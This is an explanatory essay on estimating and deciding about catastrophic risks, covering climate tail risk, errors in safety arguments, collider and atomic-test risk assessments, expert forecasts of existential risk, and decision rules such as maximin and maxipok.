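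Even if warming had an upper limit, economists would still have to decide how bad a given temperature would be. In the standard formula that Weitzman criticised, 10°C of warming reduces world output by 19 per cent. If the economy grows by 2 per cent a year for two centuries, that loss would leave people 44 times richer than today instead of 55 times. Yet one study he cites found that at 11 or 12°C, more than half of today's population would live in places where the heat could at times kill anyone exposed to it for six hours. Economists had chosen the formula for small amounts of warming, and Weitzman acknowledged that Nordhaus never meant it for such high temperatures. Using it at those temperatures in effect leaves catastrophe out of the analysis, however fat the tail of the temperature curve is.

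Weitzman argued that the atmosphere recovers too slowly for people to wait, learn how sensitive the climate is and then change course, as some critics hoped. If carbon dioxide peaked at 800 parts per million and all emissions then stopped, it would still be at about 650 after a century and 500 after a thousand years. Bostrom similarly argued that people can't manage existential risks by trial and error.

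The two economists disagreed less than the talk of infinity suggests. Nordhaus accepted that tails can matter a great deal and warned analysts to watch for them. Weitzman thought the most catastrophic outcomes would probably never happen and did not want to abandon cost-benefit analysis. They disagreed about which outcomes to include when the evidence can neither confirm nor rule them out. Nordhaus was willing to cut off the distribution where physics or economic history seemed to set a limit. Weitzman thought such a cut-off often determines the result, so whoever chooses it has to defend it.

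Weitzman distinguished between hazards rather than including every conceivable disaster. He worried less about asteroids, because astronomers can estimate that risk fairly well. He also worried less about genetically modified crops, because countless combinations of genes have already arisen in nature and the ones that survive in the wild are hard to displace. Taleb and his colleagues shared his concern with extreme outcomes but reached the opposite conclusion about the crops.

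Nordhaus suggested a way to test whether the tail matters for a decision. Suppose a city has to decide how close to a geological fault people may build. Its engineers first consider only earthquakes with at least a 1 per cent chance each year, then those with at least a 0.1 per cent chance, then 0.01 per cent. If the safe distance stays near 100 metres, they can ignore the rarer earthquakes. If it keeps rising, from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000, the distance they choose will depend on the probability at which they stop.

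## Calculated estimates, their hidden errors, and expert forecasts

Nordhaus's engineers could at least consult a record of smaller earthquakes. No comparable record exists for a machine that nobody has switched on or a bomb that nobody has tested, so analysts have to calculate a probability from what they know about how the device works, or ask experts for a judgement.

### Fault trees

The parts of a new system often have failure records even when the whole system does not. A fault tree starts from the failure that engineers want to prevent, such as a reactor losing all electrical power, and branches backwards through the events that could cause it. Where several events must happen together, the branches meet at an "and" gate, and the analyst multiplies the events' probabilities. Where any one event would be enough, the branches meet at an "or" gate, and the analyst adds the probabilities,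 which is accurate enough when they are small.

Suppose a reactor loses mains power once every ten years. It has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 100, and a set of batteries that fails one time in 1,000. The chance of losing everything in a given year is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100 million. Now suppose that once in 1,000 years a wave floods the site and knocks out all four power sources at once, much as the flood at Fukushima did. If the calculation leaves this out, the real risk is about 100,000 times the calculated one, and more testing of the generators would not reveal the error.

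Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, prefer the Bayesian network, a more flexible relative of the fault tree. It records how the probability of each event changes when others occur, so it can include a flood that makes every generator more likely to fail. But it still contains only the events that somebody thought of. Beard and his co-authors warn that a model that leaves out important detail can give decision-makers false confidence.

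Multiplication also magnifies disagreements about the inputs. Two teams estimated the chance that research on modified influenza viruses would start a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance that a laboratory worker would catch the virus by the chance that safety measures would then fail to contain it. According to Beard and colleagues, their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

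An omitted branch is one of many mistakes that a risk calculation can contain. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what the possibility of a mistake does to the final probability. When scientists report that a disaster has a one in a billion chance of happening, they mean that this is the chance if their argument is sound. Anyone deciding what to do needs the probability without that condition. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

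P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given". The scientists have estimated only P(X|A), the probability of disaster given a sound argument.

Suppose their argument has only a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and the disaster would have a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument were flawed. The first half of the formula then comes to about one in a billion, and the second half to one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. If the disaster did happen, the argument would almost certainly have been flawed.

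The same allowance for error makes little difference to larger risks:

| Reported risk | Risk after allowing for error | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500,000 | twofold |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 1,000-fold |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 1 million | 1 million-fold |

Once the reported risk is far below one in a million, its exact size no longer matters. A team that worked for years to lower its estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion would not change the real probability, unless the work also reduced the chance of a mistake.

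Ord and colleagues collected evidence on how often experts make mistakes. Journals retract about 1 in 16,000 papers in MEDLINE, a database of medical research. One statistical model suggests that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Between 1982 and 2002, 62 per cent of retractions were for honest errors. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time, even though lives depend on them. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying.

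These figures make a one in a thousand chance of a flaw look reasonable or even optimistic, although physics may be more reliable than medicine. They are much weaker evidence about P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if there is a flaw. Most mistakes are harmless. A rounding error in a paper about an asteroid, for example, does not change the asteroid's path. If P(X|not A) were one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, correcting for possible flaws would hardly change the reported figure in the example. Nobody has data on this number, and the size of the correction depends on it as much as on the error rate.

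### Theory, model and calculation

To judge how likely an argument is to be sound, Ord and colleagues divide it into a theory, a model and a set of calculations. For an asteroid, the theory is Newton's or Einstein's account of gravity. The model applies the theory to this asteroid, with its position, speed and mass, and includes a decision about which other planets to take into account. The calculations then give the chance of an impact. The theory and the model don't have to be exactly true, only accurate enough for the purpose. The probability that the whole argument is sound is

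P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

where T and M mean that the theory and the model are adequate, and C that the calculations are correct. If these probabilities were 99.9, 99 and 99.9 per cent, there would be a 1.2 per cent chance of a flaw somewhere. Analysts who only vary the uncertain numbers in their model, as many do, miss most of the ways in which it could be wrong.

Scientists have made serious mistakes of each kind. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat underground. In 1954 American physicists tested the hydrogen bomb Castle Bravo, which they expected to explode with the force of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. It reached 15 million, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the theory, but their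 model left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Doubt about the argument behind a very low risk estimate should raise the estimate. Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, a mistake could have made the risk look too high as well as too low. But if the reported risk is one in a billion, the true figure can be only slightly lower and could be much higher, so allowing for mistakes raises the average. For the same reason, doubt should lower an estimate that a disaster is 99.9999 per cent certain.

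Another objection is that the doubt can never end, because any new argument for safety could also be flawed. The doubt can't reach zero, but a second argument can shrink it. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of disaster when both fail is still one in a thousand, the risk is back to about one in a billion. Truly independent arguments are hard to find, however, because two calculations that rely on the same theory can fail together.

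Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They say that no one knows of any way it could, and that keeping hold of the pencil seems just as likely to end in disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also point out that their own argument might be wrong, but even someone who was 90 per cent sure that it was wrong should still raise a reported risk of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

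### Could an atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Before the first atomic test, physicists at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bomb, considered whether the explosion could fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air and start a reaction that would consume the whole atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the analysis and found no reasonable grounds to expect this.

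The physicist Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), finds their argument convincing but notes that it does not estimate the probability of catastrophe. They mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed. They also wrote that further work was highly desirable because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In the terms of Ord and colleagues, they thought the probability of catastrophe if their argument was sound, P(X|A), was practically zero, but admitted that the probability of the argument being unsound, P(not A), was not negligible.

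In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the Manhattan Project, had decided to call off the tests if the chance of a global catastrophe was more than three in a million, and that the calculations had put it slightly lower. Kent could not see how any calculation would have produced such a figure. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, a leading theorist at Los Alamos, who replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

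Bethe was judging whether known physics allowed the reaction. Three in a million looks less strange as a guess that allows for the physicists having missed something. It would follow from a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in the analysis and a roughly 1 in 300 chance of ignition given such a flaw. Less than nine years after the first test, the same laboratory overlooked the lithium-7 in Castle Bravo. That mistake made the bomb two to four times as powerful as expected, but it came nowhere near igniting the air. This is a reason to think that ignition was very unlikely even if the analysis was flawed.

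About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million corresponds to about 7,000 expected deaths. Compton apparently thought this was close to the most the Allies could accept in wartime.

### Colliders and cosmic rays

In 1999 people began to worry about a new machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. One fear was that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary nuclei lack. If strangelets were stable and had a negative charge, one might attract nearby nuclei and convert them into more strange matter, until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think this could not happen.

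They also had an argument that relied much less on understanding strange matter. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years, many of them with more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should have been destroyed long ago. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had used the same reasoning in 1983 to argue that colliders would not trigger vacuum decay.

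Cosmic rays hitting the Moon are an imperfect comparison for collisions in a particle collider. Debris from the Moon flies off at great speed, and a fast strangelet might pass through matter without reacting, but a head-on collision in a collider can leave a strangelet almost at rest. Arnon Dar and his colleagues therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Magnetic fields in the galaxy would slow down any strangelets these collisions made, and new stars would absorb them. If the strangelets were dangerous, astronomers would see more stars destroyed than they do.

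Dar's group and another led by Wit Busza each calculated upper limits on the risk from running RHIC for ten years. The table gives Busza's limits after a later revision and multiplies each limit by a world population of 6 billion:

| Group and assumptions | Upper limit on risk over ten years | Expected deaths at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Busza, most favourable | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Busza, less favourable | 2 in 1 million | 12,000 |
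| Busza, most cautious | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Dar, rapid destruction of the Earth | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Dar, slow destruction over a billion years | 2 in 1 million | 12,000 |

These are upper limits, not estimates, and the true risk may well be zero. But both groups at first presented them as sufficient proof of safety. Dar's group wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but at the limit it had calculated, one catastrophe would be expected in that time (50 million ten-year runs). Busza's group originally calculated a limit of about 1 in 10,000 on its most cautious assumptions, and described its cautious limits as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

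Multiplying Dar's limit by the world's population gives 120 expected deaths, and Kent objected that nobody would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill that many people. People who dislike large losses should find a small chance of killing everyone at least as bad as certain deaths equal to the expected number, so Dar's limit alone was not reassuring. Alvaro de Rujula, who led the panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. But regulators make comparisons of this kind when they decide how safe a nuclear waste site must be.

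Kent took his standard from those regulators. British policy required operators of such sites to keep reducing the risk of accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people until it was below one in a million a year. If society accepts at most a one in a million chance a year of killing about five people, the equivalent for 6 billion people is about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or one in a million billion. Dar's main limit was about two million times higher than this standard for acceptable risk. Counting future generations as well would lower the standard to about 10⁻²².

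The standard leaves out the benefits of the research, as Kent partly concedes, and it would be extremely hard to meet. If the chance of disaster given a flawed argument is 1 in 1,000, as in the example from Ord and colleagues, the chance of a flaw would have to be below one in a trillion. That would take four independent arguments, each with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. Kent doubts that a strict standard would stop science. He thinks that more theoretical work, perhaps with a cautious series of preliminary experiments, could have greatly lowered the limits for RHIC.

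Some officials at CERN and Brookhaven considered a looser standard, under which a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the annual risk of extinction from an asteroid, which is about one in a billion. Kent replied that everyone alive will die of natural causes within about 120 years anyway, but this does not entitle a company to kill a few of them sooner.

### Repeated revisions

After Kent's criticism, Busza's group removed the reassuring descriptions and declined to say what level of risk was acceptable. They also made their limits ten times stricter and put more weight on the theoretical arguments. Kent thought this was an adequate scientific response. But the US government had approved RHIC partly on the basis of the original version, and Brookhaven was still directing readers to that version on its website in April 2003.

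The limits were also weaker than they looked. Busza's limits are set at the level of danger at which cosmic rays would have produced, on average, one deadly strangelet on the Moon so far. Even at that level, the Moon would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving. By the rule of three, a limit at 95 per cent confidence would be three times as high.

Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the safety argument for observation selection effects when RHIC had already been running for five years. Their corrected estimate put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year. Ord and colleagues treat the omission as a demonstrated flaw in an important safety argument, although Thomas thinks no correction was needed. Ord and colleagues also counted about 30 steps in the argument by Dar's group. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent, far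 more than the risk the group reported.

Kent also made a mistake, doubling one of Busza's limits when he copied it. He found the error twelve years later, in 2015, after a reader queried his figures. It made no difference to his argument.

The safety case for CERN's larger machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), changed even more. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, the legal scholar Eric Johnson (2017) traces its history. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could produce a black hole. Two years later, two teams showed that the LHC might do so under certain assumptions. CERN replied in a 2003 report that any such black holes would quickly evaporate through Hawking radiation, a process that nobody had observed. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory behind Hawking radiation questioned it, and CERN commissioned new work.

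Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published the result in 2008. Ord and colleagues praise their paper for using several lines of defence:

- Several different physical theories imply that a tiny black hole would evaporate.
- A black hole that did not evaporate would probably keep its electric charge. Those made by cosmic rays would then have stopped inside the Earth or similar bodies and revealed any danger long ago.
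- If black holes were both stable and neutral, some would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet's natural lifetime. Any that grew faster would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

For the LHC to be dangerous, all of these arguments would have to fail. They share some assumptions, so multiplying their separate chances of failure would underestimate the chance that they all fail. Even so, together they are much stronger than the evaporation argument alone, which the 2003 report relied on.

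Ord and colleagues still wanted more work done before the LHC started. They supposed for illustration that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15 per cent, and they thought nobody had justified a figure that low. The argument for such a figure is that, even if the safety argument were flawed, the Earth would be in danger only if nature also contained stable black holes of a particular kind that had left intact every star astronomers checked. The LHC's own record adds very little, because ten years of safe operation would only show, by the rule of three, that the risk was below about 30 per cent a year.

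Johnson worries more about who does the safety reviews. According to CERN, half the world's particle physicists use its facilities, and all five members of the group that assessed the LHC's safety came from its own theory division. John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on one of the reports, told a magazine that the reviews were "a foregone conclusion". Simple mistakes can also survive repeated review. A magnet for the LHC exploded during a test in 2007 because its designers had overlooked a basic balance of forces, a mistake that nobody caught in four engineering reviews.

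Judges cannot redo the physics, so Johnson (2009) suggests in *The Black Hole Case* that they examine the quality of the safety case instead. They could ask whether the underlying theory is likely to be defective, whether the scientific work is careless, whether the people involved are credulous or negligent, and whether they have reasons to be biased. Ord and colleagues recommend that other scientists repeat the calculations independently, and that a red team try to show the experiment is dangerous while a blue team assesses it objectively.

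### Asking experts

For many hazards there is no physical theory to calculate from, and researchers fall back on judgement. Of the 66 sources that Beard and colleagues reviewed, 45 per cent relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, including every source on the risk from AI. They rated the available methods informally:

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness for policy |
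|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple models fitted to past events | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured discussion among experts | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
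| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The easiest methods to use tend to have the lowest ratings on other criteria, which may explain why researchers still repeat weak estimates when better ones exist. Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, are poorly suited to extinction because nobody could collect the winnings.

Beard and colleagues want more use of structured discussion, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates anonymously, read a summary of everyone's reasons, and then revise their answers over several rounds. Careful questioning can also change experts' answers. When the researcher David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease how likely a natural disease was to kill a billion people, many said that it could never happen. He asked them for a fundamental reason why not, and what properties such a disease would need. By the end only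 one still thought it impossible, arguing that public health services would always stop it in time. None of the experts would let him quote them, because they feared for their reputations.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most ambitious attempt to improve on simple surveys was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were experts on particular dangers, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events over the next year or two.

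According to Clancy, participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. The organisers next merged expert and superforecaster teams for more debate, and finally showed them the reasoning of other groups. People could revise their forecasts at each stage, and they typically spent dozens of hours on the task. Prizes went to accurate forecasts on questions about 2024 and 2030. Because forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades, the organisers also rewarded people for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

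The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, published these median forecasts. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years:

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the extinction forecasts come to about 1 in 1,300 a year for the experts and 1 in 7,800 for the superforecasters. Even the superforecasters' lower estimate is eleven times the annual risk of 1 in 87,000 that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues gave as a likely upper limit for natural extinction.

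The organisers had hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would bring the two groups closer to agreement. But few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and despite payments for persuading others. In percentage points, the groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

Practical problems may be part of the explanation. In comments under the institute's announcement, participants recalled hastily written notes, waits of a week or more for a reply, and large teams whose members mostly used anonymous usernames. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually committed to their views.

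The groups also differed before they started forecasting. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned about existential risk, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. People who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war too, which suggests that the estimates reflected a general attitude to catastrophe as well as knowledge of each danger. Those who were most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-term questions about it but drew different conclusions about the rest of the century, so they could not have settled the argument by looking up a fact.

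### How the early forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress in AI. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this outcome an 8.6 per cent chance, and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

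By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts were also more optimistic about the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, and their forecast was less accurate. Perhaps they simply expected faster change of every kind, which would explain why they were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

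Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Many questions concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly, and such assumptions work well on those questions until something unprecedented happens. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's forecast.

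The institute found no significant link between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of existential risk. So the results do not show whether the experts' 6 per cent or the superforecasters' 1 per cent deserves more trust. More questions resolve in 2030, but they will test forecasts over only eight years, while the disagreement is about the seventy years after that.

In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute selected 22 people because they disagreed about AI. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. Because of how the participants were selected, this gap does not measure how divided experts are in general. The institute also asked both groups to look for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change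 their minds the most, which gives each side a way to find out that it is wrong.

### Whether to give numbers at all

Some critics think nobody should use such figures. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that speculation gains false authority when people express it as a number. They accept that concrete evidence of an existential risk might come too late, but say that governments have to choose between many speculative dangers and do little to prepare for some of them, such as an alien invasion.

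A good forecasting record cannot show that any single forecast is right, as the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out. If a superforecaster gives many events a 17 per cent chance and about 17 per cent of them happen, the forecaster is well calibrated, but calibration describes only the whole set of forecasts. Calibration is even less help with extinction, because nobody has a record of forecasting it. The blogger titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend fitted to deaths caused by AI so far would describe present systems, not the future ones that people fear.

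The way a question is asked can also change the answer. In a public survey that accompanied the tournament, people estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they answered in percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute thought this would affect experts and superforecasters less, because they had thought about the subject or were used to probabilities. But even a much smaller effect could explain the whole difference between 6 per cent and 1 per cent.

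Beard and colleagues defend estimating risks numerically because people have to decide which dangers to work on and whether reducing one is worth increasing another. A government that refuses to give a probability still has to set a budget, and in doing so it will favour some estimates over others without anybody having to defend them. Beard and colleagues recommend following the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which states how likely something is and, separately, how confident it is in that judgement. For example, a minister learns more from an estimate of "about 5 per cent, with very low confidence" than from "5 per cent" alone.

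How much the disagreement matters depends on the decision. Clancy used the tournament's forecasts to assess whether faster scientific progress is worth the added danger from engineered pandemics. The experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk from such pandemics 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of his model, the experts' figures imply that faster science does more harm than good if the long-run future is worth more than a hundred years of present human welfare. The future would have to be worth vastly more than that for the same conclusion to follow from the superforecasters' figures. By contrast, Shulman and Thornley's case for better pandemic defences holds with either group's forecasts, because another pandemic like COVID-19 would do enough damage to justify those defences.

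## Decision rules for unlikely catastrophes

Unlike better pandemic defences, many precautions are worth paying for only if the more worried forecasters are right, so decision-makers need a rule for acting while forecasters disagree. An invented example makes the main rules easier to compare.

A chemical plant stands on an island with a million inhabitants. One kind of accident, which has never happened, would poison everybody. Engineers could rule it out by moving the storage tanks deep underground, but the island's hospitals could save 1,000 lives with the same money. Experts' estimates of the chance of the accident over the plant's lifetime range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000.

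| | No accident | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| Move the tanks | 1,000 deaths | 1,000 deaths |
| Leave the tanks | 0 deaths | 1,000,000 deaths |

### Expected value

If the chance is 1 in 100, leaving the tanks results in 10,000 expected deaths. If it is 1 in 100,000, leaving them results in 10. Moving them results in 1,000 either way, so islanders who go by expected value should move the tanks if the chance is above 1 in 1,000. Unfortunately, that figure is in the middle of the experts' range.

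They can still use the rule if they take a weighted average of the estimates. Suppose they think the most worried experts have a 10 per cent chance of being right and the least worried have a 90 per cent chance. The average is then just over 1 in 1,000, so they should move the tanks. Nearly all of that average comes from an estimate they think is probably wrong, so the decision depends on how much weight they give the most worried experts.

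Expected utility theory is a more flexible version that lets people value outcomes in a way that reflects a dislike of risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes it as the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, and lists four challenges to it: infinite or unbounded values, goods that people cannot compare, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. The islanders' probabilities are imprecise, and if they cannot agree on how much weight to give each expert, they may want a rule that doesn't use probabilities.

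### Maximin and minimax regret

Maximin is the rule of choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of moving the tanks is 1,000 deaths and the worst outcome of leaving them is a million, so an islander who follows maximin moves them. She would do the same even if the chance of an accident were one in a trillion and moving the tanks killed 900,000 people.

Bostrom rejects maximin for a different reason. No action can completely rule out extinction, so every action has the same worst outcome, and maximin then favours whichever action would be best if extinction were coming anyway. As he puts it, the rule implies that people ought to start partying as if there were no tomorrow, a conclusion he finds tempting but implausible.

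The same thing happens on the island if the underground tanks have a one in a billion chance of leaking. Everybody might then die whether or not the engineers move the tanks, and if they do, they would have been better off had the money gone to the hospitals first. That small chance changes the advice from spending almost any amount on moving the tanks to spending nothing on it.

Planning for the worst case therefore differs from maximin. A planner who studies the worst plausible accident wants to make it less likely or less deadly. She would consider it a great success to cut the accident's chance from 1 in 100 to 1 in a billion, but under maximin that reduction makes no difference as long as the accident remains possible.

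Minimax regret does better here. Regret is the gap between the outcome people get and the best one they could have had in the same circumstances. If the islanders move the tanks and there would have been no accident, their regret is 1,000 lives. If they leave the tanks and the accident happens, it is 999,000. The rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, so they move the tanks. A one-in-a-billion leak doesn't change this, because neither choice would have saved them from it and their regret would be small either way.

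But minimax regret also leaves out how likely the accident is. Islanders who followed it would give up almost 500,000 lives to prevent an accident with a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening and an expected death toll of only 10.

### The precautionary principle

Governments have written several versions of the precautionary principle into treaties and laws. Under the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which Taleb and colleagues quote, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The islanders therefore can't use the experts' disagreement as an excuse for delay. But they still have to work out whether moving the tanks is cost-effective, and that depends on the probability of the damage.

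In its strong form, the principle puts the burden of proof on those who create a potential risk, and requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. The owners of the works cannot prove that the tanks are safe, so they have to move them or close the works. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) rejects this form in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* because it "leads in no directions at all". Moving the tanks takes money from the hospitals, and closing the works might deprive the island of the chlorine that keeps its water clean. Either step could also kill people, so anyone who applied the principle consistently would have to forbid both, as well as doing nothing.

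Taleb and colleagues defend a strong form but apply it only to ruin, partly to avoid this paralysis. For lesser harms, they treat precaution as one consideration among others. For example, there was a precautionary case against cigarettes long before there was conclusive evidence that they were harmful. Limiting the strong form to ruin removes most of the difficulty, since few actions threaten everybody, but some remains when acting and not acting both risk ruin.

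In *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein accepts that it makes sense to spend money on preventing a small chance of complete disaster. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) defends precautions against worst-case scenarios whenever catastrophic outcomes are possible. He argues that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss, and that politicians delay when the costs come now and the benefits much later. These are reasons to apply expected value more carefully. He also relies on the distinction between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they don't, and this could justify going beyond expected value. It is unclear how far beyond, and the decision in the island example depends on this if the chance is really 1 in 100,000.

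Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, has a separate principle for irreversible harm, under which regulators who lack information should pay for an "option" to prevent the harm later. Suppose the islanders think the chance of an accident is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. They can reserve the underground site and commission a study, at a loss of 100 lives, to show which chance is right. They would then move the tanks only if it is 1 in 100. If the study takes a hundredth of the works' lifetime, the expected loss under this plan is about 655 lives, against 1,000 for moving the tanks at once. If it takes a tenth, the risk of an accident in the meantime raises the expected loss to about 1,105, which makes waiting worse than moving at once.

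### Maxipok

Bostrom himself suggests maxipok, short for maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. If the island were the whole world, its inhabitants would move the tanks at either probability, because that makes survival more likely. Under maxipok, unlike maximin, every reduction in the risk counts, so a one in a billion chance of a leak hardly matters.

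Probabilities matter again when there is another danger. Suppose the same money could instead pay for a sea wall that lowers the chance of losing the island by 1 in 10,000. The islanders should then move the tanks if the chance of the accident is 1 in 100, but build the wall if that chance is 1 in 100,000.

The table shows the largest number of lives that islanders following each rule would sacrifice to move the tanks. It uses the strictest form of maxipok.

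| Rule | Highest price if the chance is 1 in 100 | Highest price if it is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 10,000 | 10 |
| Maximin, if the new tanks cannot leak | Almost 1,000,000 | Almost 1,000,000 |
| Maximin, if they might leak | 0 | 0 |
| Minimax regret | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Weak precautionary principle | Whatever is cost-effective | Whatever is cost-effective |
| Strong precautionary principle | No consistent answer | No consistent answer |
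| Maxipok | Any price that leaves survival more likely | Any price that leaves survival more likely |

Hardly anyone would let half the island die to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk, and Bostrom does not ask for this. He calls maxipok a rule of thumb and accepts that preventing existential catastrophe is not the only moral aim. He recommends it for setting priorities because he thinks an existential catastrophe would destroy far more than any other disaster.

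In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), the research group Forethought disputes maxipok, the rule of maximising the chance that humanity avoids existential catastrophe. It argues that people can greatly improve the long-term future without making such a catastrophe less likely. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of survival, and the average surviving future is worth 50 points out of 100. Raising the chance of survival to 81 per cent adds 0.5 points to the expected value of the future, while raising the value of the average surviving future to 52 points adds 1.6. Someone who followed maxipok strictly would still choose to raise the chance of survival.

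Maxipok works if nearly all possible futures are either very good or very bad, an assumption that Forethought's *Against Maxipok* calls "Dichotomy". Improving a future in which humanity survives would then add little value. The assumption is easier to accept because Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes futures so flawed that little of value comes of them, though it doesn't include a future half as good as it could have been.

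### The one percent doctrine and Schneier's critique

In November 2001 American officials learned that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met leaders of al-Qaeda. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice-President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1 per cent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain. Suskind called this the "one percent doctrine" and named a book after it.

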